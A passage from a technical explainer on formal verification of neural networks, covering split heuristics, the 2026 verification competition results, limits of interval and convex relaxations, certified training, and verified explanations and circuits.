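| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |
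| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 |

The mean number of splits fell from 1,699 to 8, but most of the problems were easy. The median was 1 split for BaBSR and 0 for the new rule, and the mean time fell only from 9.8 seconds to 7.1. On the wide network, the new rule needed no more splits than BaBSR on 83% of the problems, but a few hard cases made its average higher than BaBSR's. FSB needed the fewest splits on all four networks and was faster than the new rule on three of them, even though each of its choices takes more computation.

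Li and colleagues also tested how much the counterexample contributes. When they measured the gaps at the centre of the input region rather than at the counterexample, the mean number of splits rose from 8 to 11 on the deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 on the wide one. The counterexample helped, but it accounts for little of the improvement over BaBSR on the deep network. Replacing the weights from the linear bound with gradients of the real network raised the number of splits on the deep network to more than 300,000. A split has to correct an error in the abstraction, and the real network's gradient at one point may contain little information about that error. For instance, the gradient is zero for any ReLU that is off at that point, even if the abstraction treats that ReLU as partly on.

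### The worst case

We can't expect better rules for choosing splits to make every problem easy. In 2017, "Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The easy part of the proof is that if we're told which ReLUs are on at a counterexample, we can find such an input quickly by linear programming. The other part is that any fast method for this problem would also give a fast method for other hard problems, such as 3-SAT.

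A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. We can write it as a question about a network with one hidden layer. Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, we add the neuron

ReLU(c − a − b),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output, y1, is 1 minus the sum of all these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

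The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, which have no meaning in the original problem. To exclude them, we add two neurons for each variable x and let the second output, y2, be the sum of

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

over all variables. This expression is zero at 0 and at 1, and positive in between. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 therefore exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

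The verification competition uses networks of this type to look for bugs in the verifiers. As Ladner and colleagues explain, Edoardo Manino generated 100 random formulas, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables each. Since he knew the right answers, the organisers could check every result. In 2026, four tools answered all 100 correctly. A theorem about hard cases gives little evidence of how often they occur in practice, and today's verifiers can often solve problems with far more neurons than these.

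### How far verifiers reach

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Its main track had 3,373 problems from 24 sets, covering image classifiers, aircraft systems and controllers for power grids, among others. α,β-CROWN came first, with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. It proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 real counterexamples, so it settled about 94% of the problems. As in 2025, the best tools combined linear bounds on a GPU with branch and bound.

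For comparison, the organisers included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits a problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. A simple search can find many violations, and the more elaborate methods are mainly useful for proving that none exist.

Vibecheck, a new tool, came second with 2,279 points. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines most of the methods described so far, including zonotopes, star sets, linear bounds with adjustable slopes, and branch and bound. It gave no wrong answers in the main track, while α,β-CROWN gave one and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. A program can have bugs even if the method it implements has been proved sound. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers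 will eventually have to output proofs that a separate program can check.

Progress on small networks has been rapid. Elboher and colleagues allowed 20 hours for each question about the ACAS Xu networks, and Marabou still ran out of time on many of them. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems in the competition's ACAS Xu set, with a limit of 116 seconds each. The results for larger networks vary more:

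| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

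VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved every property in its set. The much smaller vision transformers, which use attention layers to classify images, were harder to verify, even though their designers had reduced them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The vision transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets all exclude problems that simple bounds could solve, so these percentages do not describe typical inputs.

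One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems. But the set's designers had removed problems for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore not expose unsound verifiers. On another set, ACT gave seven wrong answers.

Verifiers still fail to settle some problems, even for ordinary image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with a method that makes robustness easier to prove, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 5% of the problems overall and 14% for one network. The competition used 60 of these problems, chosen to include many hard ones, and α,β-CROWN settled 38.

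Kaulen's results also show that a network's ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to what a verifier can prove about it. The network with the most timeouts classified 85% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60% as both correct and robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. The most accurate network for changes of up to 8/255 classified only 58% correctly.

The competition has one set of problems about text, safeNLP, in which a network decides whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine, or whether a medical query belongs to a given class. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier analyses only the small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, that receives 30 of these numbers. Each specification covers a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence, as well as many points that may not correspond to any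 sentence. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems, and 662 of the properties were false. A proof here does not show whether the language model places other rewordings inside the same box.

Researchers have begun to adapt refinement to language models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) applies it to transformers, the type of network that most language models use. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses the whole of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to check whether its predicted next word stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples.

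These certificates are weaker than the proofs in the competition because they depend on a safety multiplier that the researchers chose by testing. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were wrong. With a multiplier of 2, the researchers found no errors in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but this doesn't rule out errors on other inputs. Current language models can have more than a thousand times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2.

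## Why the same function can be easy or hard to analyse

The small vision transformers in the 2026 competition were harder to verify than a much larger image classifier, so a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse. The function it computes is also a poor guide, because the same analyser may find exact bounds for one network and useless bounds for another that gives the same output for every input. The theory of complete abstractions describes exactly when an analyser loses precision.

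### Complete abstractions

Let F be a program step and F# its abstract transformer. The abstraction is complete for F if, for every set of values S,

α(F(S)) = F#(α(S)),

or α∘F = F#∘α for short. On the left, we run the real step on the exact values and then describe the result. On the right, we describe the values first and then calculate with the description. Soundness only requires the right side to cover the left. Completeness requires the two to be equal, so the analyser loses nothing by working with descriptions from the start.

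The sign domain is complete for multiplication. Each of its eight descriptions records which signs (negative, zero or positive) occur in a set of numbers, and the signs in two sets determine which signs occur among their products. The domain is not complete for subtraction, because "positive minus positive" gives ⊤ (any sign) even for 5 − 3, which is positive.

Intervals are not complete for the absolute value. If S = {−5, 3}, the exact results are 5 and 3, and the smallest interval containing them is [3, 5]. But the smallest interval containing S is [−5, 3], which includes 0, so an analyser that starts from this interval gets [0, 5]. If the program then divides by the result, the analyser raises a false alarm about division by zero, as *Abstract Interpretation Repair* points out for the same function. A better transformer wouldn't help, because intervals can't represent a set with a gap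 around zero, and [0, 5] is already the exact range of |x| on [−5, 3].

A complete abstraction rules out false alarms only for properties that its domain can express, so a verifier that uses one can still be incomplete. For example, the sign domain is complete for multiplication, but it can only prove that 3 × 4 is positive, not that it is less than 20. Conversely, α,β-CROWN uses a domain that is far from complete, but it can still settle specifications by splitting the problem into cases.

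### Enriching a domain

In 2000, Roberto Giacobazzi, Francesco Ranzato and Francesca Scozzari published a general method for making a domain complete by adding as few descriptions as possible. The result is the domain's *complete shell*. *Complete abstract interpretations made constructive* (Ranzato, 1998), an earlier abstract, had announced an explicit construction for the shell, which previous work had only proved to exist in more restricted cases.

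The method works backwards from each description a in the domain to the set of all inputs that F maps into γ(a). If the domain can't describe this set exactly, we add it, along with its overlaps with the existing descriptions. We then do the same for the new descriptions, until nothing new appears. For the absolute value, the inputs that lead to [3, 5] are those in [−5, −3] or [3, 5]. Adding all such pairs of intervals, and their overlaps with ordinary intervals, makes the domain complete. The set {−5, 3} now has a description that leaves out everything between −3 and 3, so the analyser computes [3, 5].

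The smallest complete extension can be hard to understand. Suppose a counter adds 2 modulo 100, and the coarse domain only distinguishes 51 from the other numbers. Working backwards from 51, we must add {49}, then {47}, and so on. We end up with the same 51 groups that a CEGAR tool reaches by splitting off bad states.

The parity domain is also complete for this step, but it can't describe {51}, so it doesn't extend the domain we started with. The method finds the best repair for a given domain, but the repaired domain may be much larger than a different domain that is also complete for the step.

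It can also take too much computation, which is one reason Cousot gives for the limited success of analysers that refine their own domains. Refining against another abstract domain instead doesn't help if that domain can't express the missing fact either.

### One function, two programs

Whether a domain is complete depends on the steps a program takes, so two programs that compute the same function can differ in this respect. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, in *Abstract Extensionality*, give this pair:

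```
P:  x = 10
    while x > 0:
        x = x - 1

Q:  x = 10
    while x > 1:
        x = x - 2
```

Both programs end with x = 0. In both, interval analysis finds that x lies in [0, 10] whenever the program reaches the loop test. P exits the loop when x ≤ 0, so the analyser reports that x is 0. Q exits when x ≤ 1, so the analyser reports [0, 1], although x is always even and can't be 1. *Analyzing Program Analyses*, by Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato, calls the set of programs that a domain analyses without loss of precision the domain's *completeness class*. P is in the completeness class of intervals, and Q is not.

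Programs that compute different results can also look the same to an analysis. A third program starts at −9 and adds 2 while x < 0, so it ends with x = 1. Interval analysis reports [0, 1] for both this program and Q, so it can't distinguish them.

Bruni and colleagues prove that this happens with every useful abstraction. If an abstraction always gives the same result for programs that compute the same function, it either makes no approximation or can't distinguish any two programs. For a wide class of domains, they also give a procedure that turns any precisely analysable program into an equivalent one that causes false alarms. Programmers could use this to protect code against analysis. A procedure that removes false alarms would be much more useful, but for infinitely many abstractions, no algorithm can do this for every program.

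The same effect occurs in very small networks. For x in [−1, 1], both of these expressions equal x:

```
A(x) = ReLU(x + 1) - 1
B(x) = 2*ReLU(x + 1) - ReLU(x + 1) - 1
```

Since x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so does each ReLU's output. Interval analysis therefore gives [−1, 1] for A, which is exact. For B it gives [0, 4] − [0, 2] − 1 = [−3, 3], because it treats the two neurons as independent. Replacing the weights 2 and −1 with 1,001 and −1,000 would widen the bounds to [−2001, 2001], even though the network would still compute x and no test of inputs and outputs on this range could distinguish it from A or B.

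Zonotopes and linear bounds give [−1, 1] for both networks. Neither ReLU's input changes sign on this range, so these domains can treat each ReLU as x + 1, and the extra terms cancel. B is hard to analyse only for a domain that doesn't record where the two values came from.

### What intervals can prove about some network

If the way a network computes a function matters so much, we might ask whether every function has a version that is easy to analyse. For intervals, the answer is almost yes. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, consider any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ > 0. They prove that there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B of permitted inputs,

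[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B, and n#(B) is the result of interval analysis. A box can be a single point, so this includes the classical theorem that networks can approximate any such function.

The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a part of the network outputs about 1 where f is above the slice and about 0 where f is below it. This part adds many small bumps and clips the sum with 1 − ReLU(1 − v), which replaces any value above 1 with 1. Clipping keeps the analyser's bounds for the slice between 0 and 1, however much precision the analyser loses in the sum.

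On a given box, the slices well below the minimum of f evaluate to exactly 1, and those well above the maximum evaluate to exactly 0. For the slices in between, [0, 1] is correct because f passes through them. Only two slices at each end can cause an error, and their combined height is δ.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to almost all activation functions used in practice, including the sigmoid and tanh. The result only requires that the activation function can be used to build a function that never decreases and levels off at both ends. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) has this shape. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) addresses the same question for the rounded arithmetic that real computers use.

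These theorems don't give a practical way to build such networks. The bumps sit on a grid over the inputs, and with ten grid points for each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, the grid would have 10^784 points. Wang and colleagues also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient construction exists. If we could quickly convert any network into one that intervals analyse well, we could quickly estimate the range of the original network's outputs. When outputs lie between 0 and 1, always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2, but guaranteeing a smaller error is harder than solving NP-complete problems.

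### What intervals cannot prove about any network

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, found a limit that arises with only three points on a line. A classifier must give a positive output at 0 and negative outputs at −2 and 2. It must also give the correct sign within every distance ε < 1 of each point, so the regions extend up to the midpoints at −1 and 1.

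A network can compute 1 − |x| as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For x in [−ε, ε], interval analysis gives [0, ε] for each ReLU and therefore [1 − 2ε, 1] for the output. If ε < 1/2, this proves that the output is positive. If 1/2 ≤ ε < 1, the output is still positive, but interval analysis can't prove it because it includes the impossible case in which x and −x are both positive.

Mirman and colleagues prove that no feedforward ReLU network avoids this problem completely. They show that if a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, interval analysis of some box strictly between them gives an output range that includes that value. Any continuous function that meets the specification must be 0 at both −1 and 1, so for some ε below 1 the analyser can't rule out an output of 0, although the real output is positive.

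This is consistent with the approximation theorem, which provides a suitable network for each ε below 1 but lets us choose the network after fixing ε. If we fix ε = 0.99, 1 − |x| is at least 0.01 on the middle region and at most −0.01 on the outer ones. The theorem with δ = 0.005 then provides a network for which intervals prove everything. That network will still fail for some larger ε, such as 0.999 or 0.9999, because no single network is suitable for every ε below 1.

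The limits are stricter for networks with only one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and require outputs of exactly 1 or −1 at those points. For a fixed distance α of at most 1, interval analysis can't prove any network with one hidden layer robust on 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. When α = 0.5, this rules out a proof for nine or more points. Yet for any finite set of labelled points on a line, some network with one hidden layer is robust. The extra layers that the approximation theorem uses are therefore necessary for proving robustness with intervals, even when a network can be robust without them.

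### The convex barrier

More precise domains also have limits. Most domains for networks describe *convex* sets, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their members. For a single ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, the smallest convex set that contains its graph is a triangle, bounded by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and the slanted upper line. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023), Hadi Salman and colleagues showed in 2019 that no method that covers one ReLU at a time with a convex set, including intervals and DeepPoly, can be more precise than one that uses these triangles. Salman's team also found that on many networks, a substantial gap remained between what the triangles could prove and what attacks could disprove.

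The gap might have arisen only because those networks computed their functions in a way that is hard to analyse. Baader, Müller and colleagues therefore ask which functions have at least one ReLU network that a given method can bound exactly on every box. They consider continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces, which are the functions ReLU networks can compute. With one input, intervals can exactly bound some network for every function that only rises or only falls, but not for every convex function. DeepPoly and triangles can do so for both kinds.

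With two inputs, the triangle relaxation already fails to give exact bounds for max(x, y). The obvious network computes the maximum as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the triangle's upper edge gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 0.5(x − y) + 0.5. The output bound is therefore 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 when both inputs are 1, although the true maximum is 1.

Every other finite ReLU network for this function has the same problem. The proof takes a neighbourhood of a point where x = y, small enough that each ReLU's input either keeps its sign throughout or changes sign exactly on the line x = y. There, the network simplifies to the form b + wx + vy + aReLU(x − y) without loosening the bounds. The only network of that form that computes the maximum is the obvious one, which we already know has loose bounds. Yet the function is trivial to bound by hand. It never decreases when an input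 increases, so we only need to evaluate it at two corners of the box.

One remedy is to describe several neurons together. For max(x, y), a joint description of the ReLU and the neuron that passes on y can include the constraint ReLU(x − y) + y ≤ 1, which gives the exact bound. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint descriptions face a similar barrier, even if the analyser can always find the smallest convex set for a whole layer. They checked their proofs in the proof language Lean.

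In their example, the first layer of a network can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). The next layers compute

|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|

from these outputs. The true minimum is 1. Any convex description that includes (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also include (1, 1), where the expression is 0, so the analyser can't prove a lower bound above 0. Larger weights in the last layer make the error as large as we like.

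Analysing several layers together helps with this network but not in general. Mao and colleagues insert extra layers between the two halves of such a network. These layers pass their values on unchanged, so the function stays the same. If there are enough of them, even an analyser that can analyse up to 99% of the layers together can't connect the halves.

Rewriting a network can also make it easier to analyse. Mao and colleagues prove that for any ReLU network and any given input region bounded by linear constraints, there is an equivalent network for which the layer-by-layer method gives exact bounds. Their construction clips the output to its true range. We would need to know that range first, so this isn't a practical way to verify a network. But it shows that joint descriptions don't restrict which functions can have exact bounds, unlike one-neuron methods, which can't bound max(x, y)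 exactly.

Verifiers can overcome the barrier by splitting the problem into cases, since a union of convex sets need not be convex. In the worst case, branch and bound needs no more cases with the best joint description of each layer than with a one-neuron method, and on some networks it needs exponentially fewer. But each case takes much more computation, so the total time may not fall.

### Training a network to suit the analyser

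Engineers who can choose a network's weights can choose ones that make it easier to analyse. *Certified training* does this by including the analyser in the training process. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Certified training puts a box of permitted changes around each example and computes bounds on the outputs over that box. It then calculates the loss for the worst combination these bounds allow, with the correct label's score at its lower bound and all the others at their upper bounds. Reducing this loss makes the network more robust and the bounds tighter.

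Training that penalises wide bounds can change a network's weights without changing its function, as network B from earlier shows. Suppose its two neurons have outgoing weights a and b, with a + b = 1. The output is always x, but the analyser's interval has width 2(|a| + |b|). This is 6 for the weights 2 and −1, and falls to 2 when neither weight is negative. Such training therefore discourages neurons from cancelling each other out.

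But cancellation is often useful. In y + ReLU(x − y), the two y terms have to cancel when x is larger, but interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 instead of 1. So the same pressure can push a network away from functions the task requires. Singh and colleagues warn that training with an imprecise analyser can reduce ordinary accuracy significantly.

Training networks to be easier to analyse has greatly reduced their accuracy. According to Baader, Mirman and Vechev, the best result in 2018 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, was a network with 49.5% accuracy. An analyser could certify 32% of the test images as both correct and robust to changes of up to 8/255. Ordinary training gave more than 95% accuracy but no such guarantee. The loss of accuracy is still considerable, since the most accurate of Kaulen's networks for changes of this size reached only 58%.

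Training with intervals has usually given better results than training with the tighter bounds of a more precise analyser. Baader, Müller and colleagues credit the explanation to a 2022 study by Nikola Jovanović and colleagues, which found that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise. DeepPoly, for example, bounds a neuron's output from below with one of two lines, depending on the range of the neuron's input, so a tiny change in a weight can switch the line and make the final bound jump. Singh and colleagues add that precise analysers take a lot of computation to run at every training step.

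Mirman and colleagues argue that their impossibility theorem explains the loss of accuracy. The theorem is weak evidence for this, because it requires one network to work at every distance up to the midpoint between points, while certified training fixes one distance in advance. If an accurate and robust classifier exists at that distance, with some margin, the approximation theorem guarantees a network that interval analysis can certify. Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude more cautiously that if training doesn't find such a network, either the chosen architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

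### Analysability and understanding

How tight a bound is depends on both the network and the abstract domain used to analyse it. If an interval analyser certifies one network and not another, the first may be more robust, or its computations may involve less cancellation. Certified training makes such comparisons even less reliable because it shapes the network to suit one analyser.

A difference in bounds doesn't have to correspond to a difference that matters to someone who wants to know how a network works. Interval analysis gives different bounds for A and B, although B only adds and subtracts the same value, and it gives the same bounds for Q and a program that ends with a different number. So although two networks with identical outputs may use different algorithms, the dependence of bounds on internal form isn't necessarily an advantage for identifying the algorithm.

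Completeness is closer to what an explanation needs. If an abstraction is complete for a step, the description of the input determines the best description of the output, and the details it leaves out don't affect that description. This makes parity a good account of the counter, since we only need to know whether the current number is even to know whether the next one is. But the domain with 51 groups is also complete for this step, so we can't use completeness to decide which of the two a person would find easier to understand.

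## Explanations and circuits with guarantees

A verifier normally answers one yes-or-no question about a network. Researchers can run it on many related questions to find a set of pixels that is enough to determine a prediction, or a set of neurons that is enough to reproduce the network's output. The verifier then proves that the set is enough for every input in a region, whereas most interpretability methods test only a sample of inputs.

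### Pixels that determine a prediction

Take an image x that a network assigns to class t. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, call a set S of pixels a *sufficient explanation* if the network still answers t for every image x′ with

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for the pixels in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all others.

This is the local robustness specification with the pixels in S held fixed, so an ordinary verifier can check it. If S is empty, the condition is local robustness. If S contains every pixel, x is the only input left and the condition is trivially true.

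Since the full image explains nothing, researchers look for small sets of pixels. A sufficient explanation is *minimal* if removing any one of its pixels destroys the guarantee. To find one, a tool starts with all the pixels and checks them in turn, dropping each one that the verifier can prove unnecessary. A single pass is enough because fixing fewer pixels can only weaken the guarantee, so a pixel that the tool had to keep early on is still needed at the end.

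A minimal set need not be the smallest one, and a prediction may have several minimal sets. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the inputs x2 and x3 together form one minimal explanation of a prediction, and x1 alone forms another. The order in which a tool tries to drop the inputs determines which explanation it finds.

### Dropping pixels on a smaller network

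An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the search needs 784 proofs or counterexamples. Bassan and colleagues save time by running most of these checks on a smaller network with merged neurons. The following network, adapted from their running example, shows how this works. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and it predicts the class with the larger output.

```
h1 = ReLU(2*x1 + 2*x2 +   x3)
h2 = ReLU(2*x1 +   x2 + 2*x3)
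h3 = ReLU(  x1 +   x2 + 5*x3)
y1 = 2*h1 + h2 + h3
y2 = h1 + h2 + 5*h3 + 10
```

For the input (0, 1, 1), the outputs are 15 and 46, so the answer is class 2. Suppose we fix x2 and x3 and let x1 vary. Then h1 and h2 lie in [3, 5] and h3 lies in [6, 7]. If we merge all three into one neuron with the range [3, 7], y1 lies in [12, 28] and y2 in [31, 59]. These ranges don't overlap, so the merged network proves that x2 and x3 are sufficient.

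Next, the tool checks whether it can drop x2 as well. With only x3 fixed, the merged neuron ranges over [1, 7], and the outputs over [4, 28] and [17, 59]. The output ranges overlap, so the check fails. As in CEGAR, the tool then tests a counterexample on the real network. If the counterexample is genuine, the pixel has to stay, but if it is spurious, the tool splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. In this case, separating h3 from the other two is enough. The outputs then lie in [8, 22] and [37, 55], which don't overlap, so the tool can drop x2.

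An explanation that is sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the real one, because the small network's output ranges always contain the real outputs. But an explanation that is minimal for the small network may include inputs that the real one doesn't need. The fully merged network, for example, needed x2 only because its ranges were too wide.

Even when the full network is checked, an imprecise verifier can keep an unnecessary pixel in the explanation. With no inputs fixed, interval analysis of the example gives [0, 22] for y1 and [10, 55] for y2. These ranges overlap, so it can't drop x3. But y2 − y1 equals 10 − h1 + 4h3, and h1 never exceeds 5, so class 2 always wins and the true minimal explanation is empty. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore describe minimality as relative to the verifier.

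Bassan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They started with 10% of the neurons and added another 10% at each refinement. They also measured how often Anchors and SIS, two faster methods that estimate sufficiency by sampling, found sets that were actually sufficient.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per image, full network | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
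| Mean time per image, with merging | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time saved | 41% | 36% | 56% |
| Pixels kept at the time limit, full network | 409 of 784 | 449 of 1,024 | 502 of 1,024 |
| Pixels kept at the time limit, with merging | 204 of 784 | 308 of 1,024 | 231 of 1,024 |
| Anchors: sets that were sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS: sets that were sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |

The time limits for the pixel counts were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds. A search that reaches its limit still returns a sufficient set, but the set may contain pixels that the tool had no time to test. Anchors took at most about a second per image, so getting the guarantee takes much longer.

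Boumazouza and colleagues avoid most of the separate checks. They use CROWN's linear bounds to bound how much each input feature can shift the scores, and then free a batch of features at once if their combined effect can't change the answer. Testing each feature alone and then freeing all the harmless ones together would be unsound. For example, if class t leads by 1 and each of two pixels can reduce the lead by 0.6, either pixel can vary alone, but together they can change the answer.

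On a convolutional network for traffic signs, this method took 7 seconds to find sets with an average of 322 features. VeriX+, the previous best method, took 185 seconds and kept 338. On another of the four networks, VeriX+ found smaller sets, with 313 features compared with the new method's 333. The new method can leave unnecessary features in its sets because its bounds are loose. For a convolutional MNIST network, the worst-case estimate was 104 unnecessary pixels out of 122, although a final pass with an exact verifier removed only about nine.

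### What the pixels explain

A list of 204 pixels is long, but a more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only small changes to the other 580. In these experiments, they could change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.001, because the network was not very robust. The network still receives the rest of the image almost unchanged and may rely on it heavily.

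Suppose a network classifies an image as bright if its average pixel value exceeds 0.5, and every pixel of a given image is 0.9. Changing each pixel by up to 0.01 cannot alter the answer, so the empty set of pixels is a sufficient explanation, even though the answer depends equally on every pixel.

Bassan and colleagues sometimes conclude more than their verifier proved. For one traffic sign, the edges of the symbol were sufficient for the classification, and they conclude that the pixels inside are irrelevant. The verifier proved only that tiny changes to those pixels don't change the classification, so the proof doesn't cover a sign with a differently coloured interior.

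The size of an explanation also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network. In one MNIST experiment, the average set grew from 59 to 219 pixels as ε rose from 0.007 to 0.012. With ε fixed at 0.01, the average was 153 pixels when the tool tried the least sensitive pixels first and 231 when it went through the image in order. An older, stronger definition lets the pixels outside the set take any value. That would justify calling them irrelevant, but the sets have to be at least as large, and the proofs are harder.

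Bassan and colleagues support their method by citing the common view that smaller explanations are more meaningful, and suggest that watching an explanation shrink as the network is refined offers further insight. They also found that, in the traffic sign images, 93% of the pixels in their explanations lay on the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. This is useful evidence if we suspect a classifier is sensitive to the background, but it doesn't show how the network distinguishes one sign from another.

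The method works less well as an explanation when the inputs have no obvious meaning. On the medical texts from the safeNLP set, it held about 7 of the classifier's 30 input numbers fixed, but readers can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, as they can with pixels.

### Circuits that stay faithful

Sufficient explanations describe only a network's inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know which internal parts produce a behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, they replace the values of all other components, often with zero or each component's average value, which is called *patching*. They call the circuit *faithful* if the output stays close to the full network's. They usually check this on a sample of inputs.

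Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees that cover whole regions. Let f_G(z) be the network's score for the correct class on input z, and let f_C(z | α) be the circuit's score when the components outside it have the values α. A circuit is *input-robust* if, for a fixed α,

|f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region.

It is *patching-robust* on an input x if

|f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that some input in the region produces.

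Input robustness therefore varies the input, and patching robustness varies the values around the circuit.

To check input robustness, Hadad and colleagues combine the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN can then bound the difference between the two scores. The search begins with the whole network and works backwards from the last layer, removing each component if the proof still holds without it.

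They compared this with a search that measures the difference only on sampled inputs. The components were neurons in the MNIST network and filters, the pattern detectors of a convolutional layer, in the others. TaxiNet is a network for steering a taxiing aircraft using images of the runway.

| Network | Components | Mean circuit size, sampled | Mean circuit size, certified | Sampled circuits that were input-robust | Mean time to find a certified circuit |
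|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

All the certified circuits are input-robust by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but the sampling search took less than a third of a second on average.

The test was hard for the sampled circuits to pass, however. Each search used three images, and the region was made up of those images' neighbourhoods. A search with more samples might find circuits that hold up better. A circuit also fails this test if its score differs too much from the network's, even if it still gives the right answer. When Hadad and colleagues instead tested whether the winning class on MNIST kept enough of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed. They averaged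 5 neurons, compared with 12 for the certified circuits.

As with pixels, a larger input region requires a larger set of neurons. When the MNIST inputs could vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled circuits was robust. The certified circuits contained about 29 of the 34 neurons, so they did little to simplify the network.

The results for patching were similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages as replacements were patching-robust, depending on the network and the replacement. The certified circuits were again about the same size, but on CIFAR-10 that size was 66 of the 72 filters.

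A circuit may also depend on which examples a researcher used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this with a statistical technique called randomized smoothing, repeating the circuit search on random subsets of the dataset. This guarantees that the circuit stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset, but not that it matches the network on every input in a region.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

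Researchers generally consider smaller circuits easier to understand, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components:

```
v1 = x2
v2 = v3 = x1
v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2
v6 = x2 XOR x2
output = v1 XOR v2 XOR v3 XOR v4 XOR v5 XOR v6
```

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so any value XORed with itself gives 0. This means v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, v6 is always 0, and the network outputs x2. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x2 for all four possible inputs when the components outside it are set to zero.

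| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | all six components |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

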